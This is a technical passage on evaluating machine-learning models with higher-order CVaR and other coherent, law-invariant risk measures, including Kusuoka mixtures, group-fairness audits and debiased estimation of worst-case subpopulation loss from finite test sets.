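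Zou (2026), in *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk*, criticises CVaR for ignoring the tail's shape, which matters for financial assets because their returns are often skewed and heavy-tailed. This criticism does not settle whether the flat tail is preferable. The second model serves the 19% better than the first, and choosing the first means accepting a slightly higher loss for many people so that a few avoid a very high one.

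A smaller α would also separate these models, since CVaR at 5% is 0.40 for the flat tail and 0.70 for the model with the rare extreme. But no single α reproduces a higher order for every model. The order-2 value equals the CVaR of the worst 6.3% of cases for the model with the rare extreme (0.62) and of the worst 13.7% for the four groups (0.49). The more uneven the tail, the smaller the worst fraction whose CVaR matches order 2.

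### Arguments for and against a higher order

One reason to use a higher order is that many real shifts change the mix of cases by uneven amounts. CVaR has to allow for the largest likelihood ratio, even if it applies to few people. In the shifted population from the start, where group C became twice as common and group D four times, the largest ratio is 4, so CVaR needs a = 25%. The average ratio over that population is only

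$$0.56\times0.8+0.20\times1+0.16\times2+0.08\times4=1.288,$$

so order 2 needs only a = 1/1.288, or 78%. Compare this with a shift in which the model serves only the second clinic, a whole subpopulation with a share of 22%. Both measures then need a = 22%.

| Shift | Actual average loss | CVaR bound | Order-2 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| C twice and D four times as common | 0.256 | 0.36 | 0.257 |
| Second clinic only | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

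The order-2 bound is nearly exact for the uneven shift because the weights in the order-2 worst case rise linearly with the loss, as the actual ratios roughly do. The loss under most other uneven shifts would be further below the bound. For a whole subpopulation, CVaR always gives a tighter bound than order 2, because both require the same a and CVaR's uncertainty set is smaller. A higher order therefore helps with gradual changes in the mix, but it makes the bound more conservative when the new population is a part of the old one.

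Small groups provide another reason. If losses are never negative, a group's mean loss is at most the measure divided by the largest share that the group can have in a shifted population. At a = 20%, the CVaR bound for group D is 4, as calculated earlier. Under order 2, the group can reach 30% of the shifted population, and the bound is 0.493/0.30, about 1.6. The true value is 1.0, so this bound is still loose, but it is less than half the CVaR bound. A group with a very small share p can reach roughly (p/a)^(1/k) of the shifted population, so the bound weakens more slowly as groups get smaller when the order k is higher.

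The main argument against a higher order is that a limit on a norm is harder to explain than a minimum group size. Li and colleagues also criticise uncertainty sets whose form is chosen for mathematical convenience. Quoting a instead of α answers part of this objection. For the four groups, the order-2 measure supports the statement "No group of 20% or more has an average loss above 0.49". But CVaR supports the same statement with 0.40, and the reason to accept the higher number is that it covers a wider set of shifts. Explaining that set requires the average ratio, which is less familiar than a group size, though a user can still check it against a proposed change in the patient mix.

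Higher orders also depend more on the choice of loss. CVaR's worst subpopulation depends only on how the cases rank, so it stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the ranked values. At higher orders, the worst subpopulation also depends on how much worse one case is than another. Suppose the losses in the four groups are absolute errors and a developer squares them. The worst 20% for CVaR keeps the same members, but in the order-2 worst case at a = 20%, group C's share falls from 41% to 29% and group D's rises from 23% to 27%.

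The units of the loss don't matter, because multiplying every loss by a constant multiplies the measure by the same constant, but it does matter whether differences in size are meaningful. They usually are when the loss is a financial cost or a harm to patients, but they may mean little for cross-entropy. For example, probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 on the correct class give losses of 4.6 and 9.2, but typically lead to the same wrong decision. In that case, a developer who wants to give severe failures more weight can first choose a loss that reflects their consequences, and then choose the order.

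Higher-order measures can also be more sensitive to single cases. Pichler proves that changing the losses alters the measure by at most 1/α times the k-norm of the change. If one loss among n cases changes by d, this bound is d/(α n^(1/k)), which shrinks much more slowly with n at higher orders. For example, if a labelling error raises one loss in group A from 0.1 to 5.1 in a test set of 10,000 cases with the same mix of the four groups, then at a = 20% CVaR rises by about 0.002 and the order-2 measure by 0.015. Averaging losses over cases with similar core attributes reduces this effect, but helps little with attribute combinations that have only a few cases. Higher orders can also need far larger test sets for a reliable estimate.

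### Choosing the level and order

It is natural to choose the smallest share a first, because its meaning doesn't depend on the order. Li and colleagues suggest basing it on a group that the model must serve. To ensure good performance for Warfarin patients of every race aged 50 or over, they set a to the share of the smallest such group, which is 5% of the data. The size of the dataset and the complexity of the core attributes also limit how small a can be. At a = 5%, the levels are 0.05 for order 1, 0.22 for order 2 and 0.37 for order 3.

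If there is no obvious share to use, a user can instead set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest share at which the measure stays within that limit. For the four groups and a limit of 0.45, the smallest share is 16% at order 1 and 25% at order 2. These shares are comparable because both refer to whole subpopulations. Comparing the levels, 0.16 and 0.50, would make the order-2 result look much worse than it is.

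Order 1 is a sensible default because it gives the lowest bound for any whole group and its level needs no conversion. A higher order makes sense if the loss measures severity on a meaningful scale and very high losses matter more than their share of the tail suggests, or if past shifts were uneven. Data from another year or hospital can help show whether shifts were uneven. A tester can estimate the likelihood ratio of the core attributes between the two datasets, then compute its maximum and its average over the newer one. If the average is close to the maximum, a higher order mostly adds conservatism. If the average is much lower, as in the shift with an average of 1.288 and a maximum of 4, order 2 may give a tighter bound. The estimated maximum is very noisy when some attribute combinations are rare, so it is better to compute the ratio for broad groups.

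To choose the order and the radius of the ball for training, Duchi and Namkoong use validation sets that deliberately differ from one another. They sort the training data by the outcome to be predicted and cut it into five equal groups. They put 80% of each group into a common training set and keep the other 20% as a validation set. They then train a model for each combination of order and radius, and choose the combination with the lowest loss on the worst of the five validation sets. Ordinary cross-validation uses random splits, which all resemble the full population, so it tends to favour the settings with the best average performance.

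Their other heuristic selects the settings with the lowest loss on a small dataset from a subpopulation where models do worse than average. They tested both heuristics on simulated regression problems with 1,000 training points. When a hidden minority made up 10% of the data, sorting by outcome reduced the minority's loss while raising the average loss very little. In another simulation, the relation between features and outcome varied continuously, and the test population was an extreme case that never occurred in training. Sorting by outcome was somewhat too conservative in this simulation, but tuning on 100 extra observations from a point halfway to the extreme worked well and reduced average performance only a little.

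These results come from small synthetic problems, and Duchi and Namkoong regard the right choice of divergence and radius as an open question. The sorted splits are also less informative for evaluating a finished model, because each of the five groups is a whole subpopulation with a 20% share. Every member of a group has a likelihood ratio of 5, so the ratio's power means are the same at every order and can't be used to tell which order matches the shifts the model will face. Splits by time or place are more useful for this, though the sorted splits can still be used to compare trained models.

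A single level may also be too rigid. Zou lets the level depend on the size of the loss, with a small tail share for moderate losses and a larger one for extreme losses. For example, CVaR with a share of 5% for losses below 0.6 and 20% above gives 0.60 for the four groups, between the ordinary values of 0.70 at 5% and 0.40 at 20%. The motive is financial, since holding reserves against every conceivable catastrophe would be unrealistically expensive. For a model that must not fail small groups badly, this relaxes the standard for extreme losses, where it matters most. Also, when the level varies, adding the same amount to every loss does not always add that amount to the measure.

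## Coherent risk measures as mixtures of subpopulation sizes

Higher-order CVaR can be written as a worst case over weighted averages of ordinary CVaRs, each of which is the loss of the worst subpopulation of some size. This form avoids the power k, which has no obvious meaning for someone who wants to know how a model treats groups of different sizes. Every risk measure that satisfies the four coherence axioms and depends only on the distribution of losses can be written this way.

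### Four axioms for prediction losses

A risk measure ρ is coherent if it satisfies these conditions for all losses ℓ and ℓ′ on the same population:

| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | ρ(ℓ) ≤ ρ(ℓ′) if ℓ ≤ ℓ′ on every case |
| Translation equivariance | ρ(ℓ + c) = ρ(ℓ) + c for every constant c |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(cℓ) = cρ(ℓ) for every c > 0 |
| Convexity | ρ(tℓ + (1 − t)ℓ′) ≤ tρ(ℓ) + (1 − t)ρ(ℓ′) for t between 0 and 1 |

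CVaR satisfies all four at every order. The axioms come from finance. *Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) applied them to the mean losses of groups that differ in a sensitive feature such as gender. It added law invariance and aversity, which requires the measure to exceed the average unless all groups have the same loss. Any such measure is the average plus a penalty for unevenness. For the four groups, the CVaR of 0.40 at α = 0.20 is the average of 0.17 plus a penalty of 0.23.

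Monotonicity means that a model with a lower loss on some cases and a higher loss on none can't get a worse value. Some natural measures violate this, such as the average plus three standard deviations. If a developer removes all of group A's loss and changes nothing else, this measure rises from 0.65 to 0.68 because the gap between group A and the others widens. Williamson and Menon also exclude the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation from their class, but they say that it fails convexity. In fact the standard deviation is convex, and the axiom that fails is monotonicity. Someone who cares only about equality might accept the rise, but competition between groups is a better reason to doubt the axiom. If a model ranks applicants for a fixed number of places, better predictions for one group can cost another group places, and a loss that measures only prediction error doesn't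 capture this.

When the risk measure sets a bank's capital buffer, as in *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013), translation equivariance means that a guaranteed extra loss of a million dollars requires a million more in capital. For a model, it means that an extra loss of 0.1 on every case raises the measure by 0.1, however uneven the losses already are. This helps when label noise adds the same amount everywhere, since the noise then can't change which of two models scores better. Measures of pure inequality don't satisfy the axiom. In the class that *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) studies, the weights on the groups add up to zero, so a model with a loss of 1.0 on every group scores as well as one with no loss. The axiom is also doubtful when harm begins at a threshold. If predictions become dangerous at a loss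 of 1.05, an extra 0.1 for everyone endangers group D and hardly matters to group A.

Positive homogeneity means that doubling every loss doubles the measure. This makes the choice of units irrelevant, but the axiom is wrong if harm grows faster than the loss, as when a dosing error of 4 mg is far more than twice as dangerous as one of 2 mg. The tilted risk, (1/t) log E[exp(tℓ)], satisfies the other three axioms but not this one. For the four groups with t = 2, it is 0.21, and doubling every loss raises it to 0.58 rather than 0.42. The alternative is to keep the axiom and change the loss, for example by squaring the dosing error. A squared error is easier to explain to a clinician than a value of t.

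Convexity means that the risk of a mixture of models is at most the weighted average of their risks. Suppose two models are each wrong on 4% of cases, with no case in common, and a system picks one of them at random for each prediction. Its expected loss is 0.5 on 8% of cases. The CVaR at 5% is 0.80 for either model and 0.50 for the system. The value-at-risk at 5% is 0 for either model but 0.5 for the system, so value-at-risk is not convex.

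Williamson and Menon give a different reason for requiring convexity. Together with positive homogeneity, it implies that the measure of a sum of losses is at most the sum of their measures. Without this property, an auditor could lower the total by dividing the population. Suppose a model's errors, each with a loss of 1, occur at two clinics, and the people affected at each clinic make up 4% of the whole population. The value-at-risk at 5% is 1 for the whole population, but it is 0 if the auditor counts only the errors at either clinic and sets all other losses to zero. CVaR at the same level is 0.80 for each clinic's errors and 1.00 for the whole. Because CVaR has the property, splitting the audit cannot lower the total.

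Li and colleagues interpret convexity to mean that extra errors matter more when a model is already performing badly, which is true only for errors that fall on particular groups. Raising group A's loss from 0.1 to 0.2 does not change the CVaR at 20%, but raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.05. Raising everyone's loss by 0.1, however, always raises the CVaR by 0.1, because of translation equivariance.

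A convex risk measure can be lower for a more harmful model if the loss doesn't reflect the harm. Suppose that two dosing models each overdose 4% of patients by 10 mg, again with no patient in common. Averaging their recommendations overdoses 8% of patients by 5 mg. The CVaR of the error at 5% falls from 8 mg to 5 mg, but if 5 mg is enough to cause a bleed, twice as many patients bleed. If the loss is 1 for a bleed and 0 otherwise, the CVaR rises from 0.80 to 1.00. This doesn't violate convexity, because the loss of an averaged dose is not the average of the two losses.

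### From the axioms to a set of shifted populations

Anyone who accepts the four axioms is judging models by a worst case over shifted populations, whether or not they think of it that way. A convex function, if it has no awkward jumps, is the highest of the flat functions that lie below it. A convex risk measure therefore has the form

$$\rho(\ell)=\sup_{L}\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[L\,\ell]-\text{penalty}(L)\big\},$$

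where L assigns a weight to each case. The other axioms restrict L. If L were negative on some cases, lowering the loss there without limit would raise the measure without limit, which monotonicity forbids. Adding a constant c to every loss adds c times the average of L, so translation equivariance makes that average 1. Scaling the loss scales the first term but not the penalty, so under positive homogeneity the penalty must be either zero or infinite. What remains is a set of likelihood ratios, and the measure is the highest expected loss over the corresponding populations.

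Without positive homogeneity, the risk measure again includes a penalty. The tilted risk of 0.21 is the expected loss on a shifted population minus a penalty for how far that population is from P, so the tilted risk alone doesn't bound any group's loss.

### Kusuoka's theorem

Law invariance then determines the form of the set. In 2001, Kusuoka proved that on a population without atoms, every law-invariant coherent measure that meets a mild continuity condition is a worst case over mixtures of CVaRs:

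$$\rho(\ell)=\sup_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\int_{(0,1]}\mathrm{CVaR}_a(\ell)\,d\lambda(a).$$

Here λ is a set of weights, adding up to 1, on subpopulation sizes a, and Λ is a collection of such sets of weights. A population has no atoms if any group in it can be divided into smaller groups. The converse is easier to prove and doesn't need this condition, because CVaR satisfies the axioms, and averaging and taking a supremum preserve them.

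The simplest case has only one mixture in Λ. Half the CVaR at 20% and half the average, which is the CVaR at 100%, gives

$$0.5\times0.40+0.5\times0.17=0.285$$

for the four groups. Everyone keeps a weight of at least 0.5, and the worst fifth gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3. So 0.285 is the highest average loss over populations in which no kind of case becomes less than half as common or more than three times as common. It is not a bound for a group of 20%, because serving only that group would reduce everyone else's weight to zero. To get the group bound one has to subtract the average's part and double the rest: 2 × (0.285 − 0.085) = 0.40.

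The proof of the theorem starts from the set of weights L. Since ρ depends only on the distribution of losses, moving the same losses to other cases cannot change it. For each L, one can therefore use the arrangement that gives the highest expected loss, which puts the highest weights on the highest losses. With the cases in a line, worst first, that value is

$$\int_0^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(\ell)\,du.$$

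The optimal-transport description by Bonalli and colleagues only gives a set of possible distributions for the weights. To get Kusuoka's form, we also use the fact that the weights never increase along the line, so they can be split into flat layers that all start at the worst case and extend different distances. A layer that extends to position a is a multiple of the weights for the CVaR at a, which are 1/a up to a and zero after it, so adding up the layers gives a mixture of CVaRs.

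This can be checked on the order-2 measure at α = 0.20, whose worst case for the four groups gives weight 34.5 to group D, 3.9 to group C and nothing to the rest. One layer has height 3.9 and covers the worst 10%, so it contributes 3.9 × 0.10 = 0.39 of the total weight. The other has height 30.6 and covers the worst 2%, contributing the remaining 0.61. The measure is therefore

$$0.61\times\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.02}+0.39\times\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.10}=0.61\times1.00+0.39\times0.60\approx0.845,$$

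the same value as the formula with squares and roots.

The rearrangement depends on the condition about atoms. If the four groups were indivisible, no reassignment of losses to whole groups would leave the distribution unchanged, because no two combinations of their shares have the same total. Every measure would then be law-invariant by default, including the mean loss of group A, which is coherent and equals 0.1. No mixture of CVaRs can equal it, since every CVaR is at least the average loss of 0.17. Partial membership avoids this problem by allowing groups to be divided. A test set of equally weighted cases also avoids it, because its losses can be permuted freely.

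### The mixtures behind order k

Li and colleagues work out the set Λ for higher-order CVaR. (An earlier paper, *Kusuoka Representation of Higher Order Dual Risk Measures*, also describes such sets by limits on a norm.) For order k > 1 and level α, it contains every mixture λ that satisfies

$$\int_0^1\left(\int_{[u,1]}\frac{1}{a}\,d\lambda(a)\right)^{k_*}du\;\le\;\frac{1}{\alpha^{k_*}}.$$

The inner integral is the total height of the layers that reach position u, which is the weight of the case at u. The condition is therefore the earlier limit on the norm of the likelihood ratio, written in terms of subpopulation sizes.

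If λ puts everything on a single size a, the weight is 1/a up to position a and zero beyond it. The left side is then a · a^(−k*), and the condition becomes

$$a^{\,k_*-1}\ge\alpha^{k_*},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a\ge\alpha^{k_*/(k_*-1)}=\alpha^k.$$

This is the familiar minimum share for a whole subpopulation. Smaller sizes can enter only as part of a mixture. Put weight t on the CVaR at a small size s and the rest on the average. For order 2, the left side works out as 1 + t²(1/s − 1), so the largest permitted weight is

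$$t=\sqrt{\frac{1/\alpha^2-1}{1/s-1}}.$$

At α = 0.20 this gives:

| Subpopulation size s | Largest weight t on its CVaR |
|---|---|
| 4% | 100% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.01% | 4.9% |

The weight never reaches zero, so the order-2 measure takes some account of arbitrarily small groups. Suppose a model has a loss of 10 on 0.1% of cases and 0.1 on all others. The CVaR at 20% is 0.15, but the order-2 measure is 1.64.

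The mixtures also give a bound for groups below the minimum share. Since the order-2 measure is at least t times the CVaR at s plus 1 − t times the average, anyone who knows the measure and the average can solve for the CVaR at s. For groups of 2%, t is 0.70, and the four-group values give

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.02}\le\frac{0.845-0.30\times0.17}{0.70}\approx1.13.$$

The true value is 1.00. So a reader of an evaluation can convert an order-2 figure into a statement about groups of a given size without seeing the individual losses.

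The mixture depends on the model. For the retrained model from the discussion of higher orders, which has a loss of 0.6 on groups C and D, all the weight can go on the CVaR at 10%, which gives the order-2 value of 0.60. The original model's value comes from the mixture of the CVaRs at 2% and 10%. Two models with different order-2 values may therefore be measured on groups of different sizes, which is appropriate for a worst case but makes the difference harder to interpret.

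### Spectral measures

A spectral measure uses one mixture, fixed in advance, for every model. CVaR is a spectral measure with all its weight on one subpopulation size, and the average that came to 0.285 above is another spectral measure. Equivalently, a spectral measure gives each case a weight that depends only on its position in the line. *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (Pichler and Shapiro, 2012) shows that each non-increasing weighting of positions corresponds to exactly one mixture.

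For example, let the case at position u have weight 1/(2√u), so that the worst share p of the population gets √p of the total weight. Group D then gets 14% of the weight, group C 17%, group B 23% and group A 45%, and the measure is 0.32. Half of the mixture is on the plain average, and the other half is spread over all subpopulation sizes down to zero. Retraining lowers the measure to 0.28, so it can reflect the fall in the highest group loss without a change of mixture.

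According to *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021), spectral measures are exactly the coherent, law-invariant measures that are additive for losses that rank the cases in the same order, again under a mild continuity condition. Suppose a delay costs 1 for every patient in groups C and D, and a wrong dose costs a further 1 in group D. The CVaR at 20% is 0.50 for the delay and 0.10 for the wrong dose, and the CVaR of the combined cost is their sum, 0.60. The order-2 measures are 1.00 and 0.71, but the measure of the combined cost is 1.69, slightly less than their sum, because no single mixture is the worst for both.

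The set of mixtures Λ is not unique, because adding mixtures that never exceed the existing maximum leaves the measure unchanged. For example, the CVaR at 20% equals the worst case over the CVaRs at all sizes from 20% to 100%. Pichler and Shapiro prove that a smallest closed set always exists, and that for a spectral measure it contains only one mixture. An evaluator who can say how much each subpopulation size matters can therefore specify a spectral measure. If the evaluator instead chooses the order and level of a higher-order measure, a norm determines the mixtures, which has the advantage of including some the evaluator didn't think of.

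### Why named groups fall outside the scheme

Many audits report the highest mean loss over a fixed list of groups. For the two age bands in the example, this is 0.286, the mean loss for older patients. The measure is coherent because it is a worst case over two shifted populations, one with only younger patients and one with only older ones. But it is not law-invariant, because it depends on which patients have which losses. Suppose the patients in group D, who have a loss of 1.0, exchange losses with an equal number of patients in group C, who have a loss of 0.5. This leaves the distribution of individual losses unchanged, along with every CVaR and every mixture of CVaRs. The mean loss for older patients, however, rises to 0.321, so no mixture of CVaRs can reproduce this measure.

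Li and colleagues state that the worst case over any set of shifted populations is law-invariant, but the two age bands are a counterexample. For law invariance, the set must contain every rearrangement of its weights, as Pichler and Shapiro note. This correction does not affect Li and colleagues' theorem about mixtures.

Law invariance requires adding all the rearrangements. The rearrangements of a group with a 28% share include every subpopulation of that size, so the worst case rises from 0.286 to the CVaR at 28%, which is 0.34. This is the lowest law-invariant bound that covers the two age bands. It is higher by about 0.06 because it also covers groups of the same size that nobody named.

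That protection may not be what an auditor needs. Anti-discrimination law names particular groups, and a regulator may reasonably treat a loss for one of them as more serious than the same loss elsewhere. This preference violates law invariance but can satisfy all four coherence axioms. *Risk-averse Fair Multi-class Classification* (2025) takes this approach by measuring risk within each named group and then combining the results, for example by taking their average or maximum.

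If the groups cover the whole population without overlapping, there is also a law-invariant version. With group membership as the only core attribute, the highest group mean is the largest value of μ(Z), which is the limit of the CVaR of μ(Z) as α approaches 0. Williamson and Menon obtain the worst group loss this way, and also allow the user to replace the population shares with other weights, such as equal weights for all groups. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) similarly starts from reference weights on a list of groups and limits how far a shift can raise them. With equal weights on the four groups, the CVaR at 50% is the average of the losses in groups C and D, 0.75, and the CVaR at 25% is group D's loss, 1.00. The level is then a share of the list of groups instead of a share of the people, so splitting one group into two can change the result even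 if every patient's loss stays the same.

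## Estimating the measures from a finite test set

We calculated the values so far as if we knew the loss distribution exactly. A tester has only a sample, which may by chance contain too many or too few of the worst cases. Those cases affect a tail measure far more than they affect an average.

### Sorting and averaging observed losses

The plug-in estimate of the CVaR of individual losses treats the test set as if it were the population. It is the average of the worst αn of the n losses, with a fractional weight on the smallest of these if αn is not a whole number.

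Suppose each case has the mean loss of its group, and a test set of 2,000 cases happens to match the population. The estimates then equal the values calculated earlier, 0.40 at α = 0.20 and 0.70 at α = 0.05.

The minimum formula also gives a standard error. At a fixed threshold q, the total is q plus an ordinary average of excesses divided by α, so its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big((\ell-q)_+\big)}{n}}.$$

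Estimating the threshold adds almost no error, because the threshold minimizes the total and small errors in it barely change the total near that minimum. At α = 0.20, the excess over 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.136, so the standard error is 0.015 and the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is 0.40 ± 0.03. At α = 0.05, the interval is 0.70 ± 0.06. The interval for the plain average is much narrower, at 0.170 ± 0.007.

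At α = 0.05, all the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the number of group D cases in the sample. Each extra one displaces a group C case from the worst 100 and raises the estimate by 0.005. Random samples of 2,000 contain 40 group D cases on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so a typical interval has to allow for 12 more or fewer cases, which would move the estimate up or down by 0.06.

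In general, about αn cases carry the information. If s² is the variance of the losses within the worst share α, and m is the amount by which the CVaR exceeds the value-at-risk, the formula above becomes

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{s^2+(1-\alpha)\,m^2}{\alpha n}.$$

The s² term alone would apply to the average of αn randomly chosen cases. The other term is needed because the number of cases above a given threshold also varies from sample to sample. A tester who treats the worst 400 cases as a simple random sample omits this second term and gets a standard error of 0.012 instead of 0.015.

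*The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) proves that for losses between 0 and B, the error of the plug-in estimate is at most of order B/√(αn), and that no estimator can guarantee a better rate. The proof compares two populations that are hard to distinguish from a sample. For example, at α = 0.05, two classifiers with error rates of 2.5% and 2.85% have CVaRs of 0.50 and 0.57 under 0–1 loss. In 2,000 cases, they make 50 and 57 errors on average, but each count varies by about 7 between samples, so the worse classifier often scores better.

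### Why the plug-in estimate is too low on average

At any fixed threshold, the total computed from a sample is correct on average. The plug-in estimate, however, uses the threshold with the lowest total in that particular sample, and the average of a minimum is never higher than the minimum of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_\eta \widehat{T}(\eta)\Big]\;\le\;\min_\eta \mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{T}(\eta)\big]=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell),$$

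where T̂(η) is the total in the sample. The bias is easiest to see in a tiny test set. With 10 cases and α = 0.10, the estimate is the highest of the 10 losses. Only 18% of such test sets include anyone from group D, and 35% include nobody from C or D. The estimate averages 0.48, while the true CVaR is 0.60.

For a loss with density f(q) at the quantile, the bias is approximately −(1 − α)/(2n f(q)), so it shrinks in proportion to 1/n and soon becomes much smaller than the standard error. In the earlier example, where the classifier's probability on the correct class is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the CVaR of the cross-entropy at α = 0.05 is 4.0. With 2,000 cases, the bias is about −0.005 and the standard error 0.14.

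The bias is larger when the loss distribution has a gap at the quantile. For the four groups at α = 0.10, the total is flat between 0.2 and 0.5. Sampling noise tilts this stretch one way or the other, and the estimate always takes the total at whichever end is lower. With 2,000 cases the bias is about −0.008. It shrinks only as 1/√n, the same rate as the standard error, so the usual confidence interval is unreliable however large the test set is.

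### Estimating conditional losses by regression

The worst-case subpopulation loss, the CVaR of μ(Z), is harder to estimate because a test never reveals μ(Z) itself. If Z defines a few large groups, the average loss in each group is a good estimate. For continuous attributes or many combinations, Li and colleagues use a regression, in these steps:

1. Split the test cases at random into K folds of equal size, and set one fold aside.
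2. On the other folds, fit a regression that predicts the loss from Z. Call its predictions μ̂(Z).
3. On the same folds, find q̂, the value that a share α of the predictions exceed.
4. On the fold set aside, compute the CVaR of the predictions with the minimum formula.
5. Add a correction, which is the sum of ℓ − μ̂(Z) over the cases with predictions of at least q̂, divided by α times the number of cases in the fold.
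6. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and average the K results.

The tester can use any regression method and can choose between methods by cross-validation. Finding the quantile requires only the core attributes, so the tester can also use unlabeled cases for that step.

The estimator evaluates the regression on a held-out fold because a flexible regression can memorise the losses it trains on. If it were evaluated on those same cases, its predictions would equal the individual losses, the correction would be zero, and the result would be the CVaR of individual losses, which includes all the label noise that conditioning on Z is meant to remove. Rotating the folds lets every case contribute to the final estimate.

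### What the correction removes

Without the correction, errors in the regression carry over into the estimate. Suppose the regression predicts a loss of 0.7 for group D instead of 1.0 and is right about the other groups. The CVaR of its predictions at α = 0.05 is then 0.58 instead of 0.70. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn of this problem at small α, because regularisation, which keeps a regression from fitting noise, can also smooth over small regions with high losses. A regression that does fit noise makes the estimate too high. If the true expected loss is 0.2 for everyone, but the regression predicts 0.1 for a random half of the population and 0.3 for the rest, the CVaR of the predictions at α = 0.20 is 0.30 instead of 0.20.

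The correction fixes both estimates. In the first example, group D makes up two fifths of the worst 5% and its losses exceed the predictions by 0.3, so the correction adds 0.12, raising the estimate to 0.70. In the second, the actual losses of the selected cases are on average 0.1 lower than predicted, so the correction lowers the estimate to 0.20.

To see why this works, write τ̂(Z) for the weight given to each case, 1/α if its prediction is at least q̂ and 0 otherwise. Apart from small differences in the threshold between folds, the minimum formula gives the average prediction over the selected cases. Adding the correction gives

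$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\tau(Z)\,\hat\mu(Z)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\tau(Z)\,(\ell-\hat\mu(Z))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\tau(Z)\,\ell\big],$$

which is the average actual loss of those cases. The regression therefore determines only who belongs to the worst subpopulation, and the losses in the held-out fold determine how badly the model does on it.

The remaining error comes from selecting the wrong cases. If the predictions are off by at most δ, only cases with expected losses close to the threshold can be misclassified. Their share is roughly proportional to δ, and so is the error from swapping one case for another, so the total error is proportional to δ². Without the correction, the total error is proportional to δ. Statisticians call an estimator debiased if it has no error proportional to δ.

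Large errors on a small group still distort the estimate. If the regression predicts 0.4 for group D, below its prediction for C, the selected 5% comes entirely from C and the corrected estimate is 0.50. The correction doesn't change the estimate, since the predictions for C are accurate. Such errors make the estimate too low, because the selected cases form a real subpopulation, whose average loss cannot exceed that of the worst one.

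### When the normal confidence interval holds

Li and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate is approximately normally distributed in large samples, with variance σ²/n, where

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\mathrm{Var}\big((\mu(Z)-q)_+\big)+\mathrm{Var}\big(\tau(Z)\,(\ell-\mu(Z))\big),$$

q is the true quantile of μ(Z), and τ(Z) is the worst-case weight. The first variance reflects chance in how many cases of each kind the sample contains, as with directly observed losses. The second reflects the variation of individual losses around μ(Z) in the worst subpopulation.

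The second source often matters more. When the loss is 0 or 1 and the group losses are error rates, the intervals for 2,000 cases are 0.40 ± 0.05 at α = 0.20 and 0.70 ± 0.10 at α = 0.05. If every case had exactly its group's mean loss, the margins would be ± 0.03 and ± 0.06. The calculation breaks ties within a group at random. Conditioning on Z removes label noise from the quantity being estimated but not from the test data.

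The result depends on three main conditions. The losses must have finite variance, and their conditional variance given Z must be bounded. The regression's largest error and the error in the estimated quantile must both shrink faster than n^(−1/3). The distribution of μ(Z) must have a positive density at the quantile, which rules out jumps and gaps there.

A rate of n^(−1/3) is slower than the n^(−1/2) of an ordinary average, so the condition allows flexible regressions, but it is hard to meet when Z has many attributes. For a function with two derivatives and d continuous attributes, the best error a regression can guarantee shrinks like n^(−2/(4 + d)), ignoring logarithms, which is faster than n^(−1/3) only when d = 1. With more attributes, the conditional loss has to be smoother or simpler, for example by depending on only a few of them.

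The density condition fails whenever the core attributes define only a few groups, as in the running example. At α = 0.05 the threshold falls inside group C, and the rule in step 5 selects all of C, so it selects 10% of the population instead of 5%. If the regression predicts 0.7 for group D and 0.45 for C, the predictions have a CVaR of 0.55. The correction should add 0.15 but adds 0.20, giving 0.75 instead of 0.70. Subbaswamy and colleagues solve this by adding a tiny random number to each prediction to break the ties. They prove that random numbers between 0 and ε change the target by at most ε, and they use ε = 0.00001 in their sepsis study.

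Li and colleagues tested two-stage estimation in a simulation. The labels followed a linear rule that reversed for the 5% of cases with the highest values of one input, the core attribute. They ran the procedure 40 times at each sample size from 1,000 to 256,000, with α = 0.30, and the estimates approached the true value of 0.647 as the sample size grew. This convergence does not show that 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time.

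They also prove error bounds that hold at any sample size. For losses between 0 and B, one bound includes two terms that depend on the regression. The first shrinks roughly like 1/√n, and the second is the distance between μ(Z) and the closest function the regression method can represent. A more flexible method reduces the second term but increases the first, which becomes too large to be useful for a deep network.

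Another bound replaces the flexibility term with the regression's excess error on held-out cases. A deep network can have a small held-out error, so this bound can cover core attributes such as images or text. But it also adds a term that shrinks only like n^(−1/4). With 2,000 cases, five folds and α = 0.20, this term is 3.7 times B if the unspecified constant in the theorem is 1 and the bound must hold with 85% probability. Reducing it to a tenth of B would take nearly four billion cases. The bounds help explain what the error depends on, but a tester who needs a usable interval has to rely on the normal approximation.

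### A dispute over debiasing

Subbaswamy and colleagues had proposed a similar estimator, which also covers shifts that hold some variables fixed. The main difference is that their method estimates the threshold on the other folds and keeps it, whereas Li and colleagues minimise over the threshold again in the held-out fold.

Li and colleagues argue that this makes the earlier estimator flawed. If the threshold comes from elsewhere, they say, the estimator needs to correct for errors in both the threshold and the regression, but it corrects only for those in the regression. They conclude that it "does not appear debiased" and that the proof of its large-sample behaviour is wrong. They also object that the proof cites Danskin's theorem, which concerns the derivative of an optimal value, although the formula contains no optimisation.

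The estimator appears to be debiased. The slope of the total is zero at the true quantile, so a small error in the threshold has no first-order effect and needs no correction. The proof by Subbaswamy and colleagues uses the same fact, with the terms containing the threshold canceling because the selected share is fixed at α. In the cross-entropy example at α = 0.05, a threshold that is too high by 0.1 raises the total by only 0.005.

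This reasoning requires a positive density at the quantile, which both papers assume. For the four groups at α = 0.05, the total has a kink at its minimum, and lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the total from 0.70 to 0.75.

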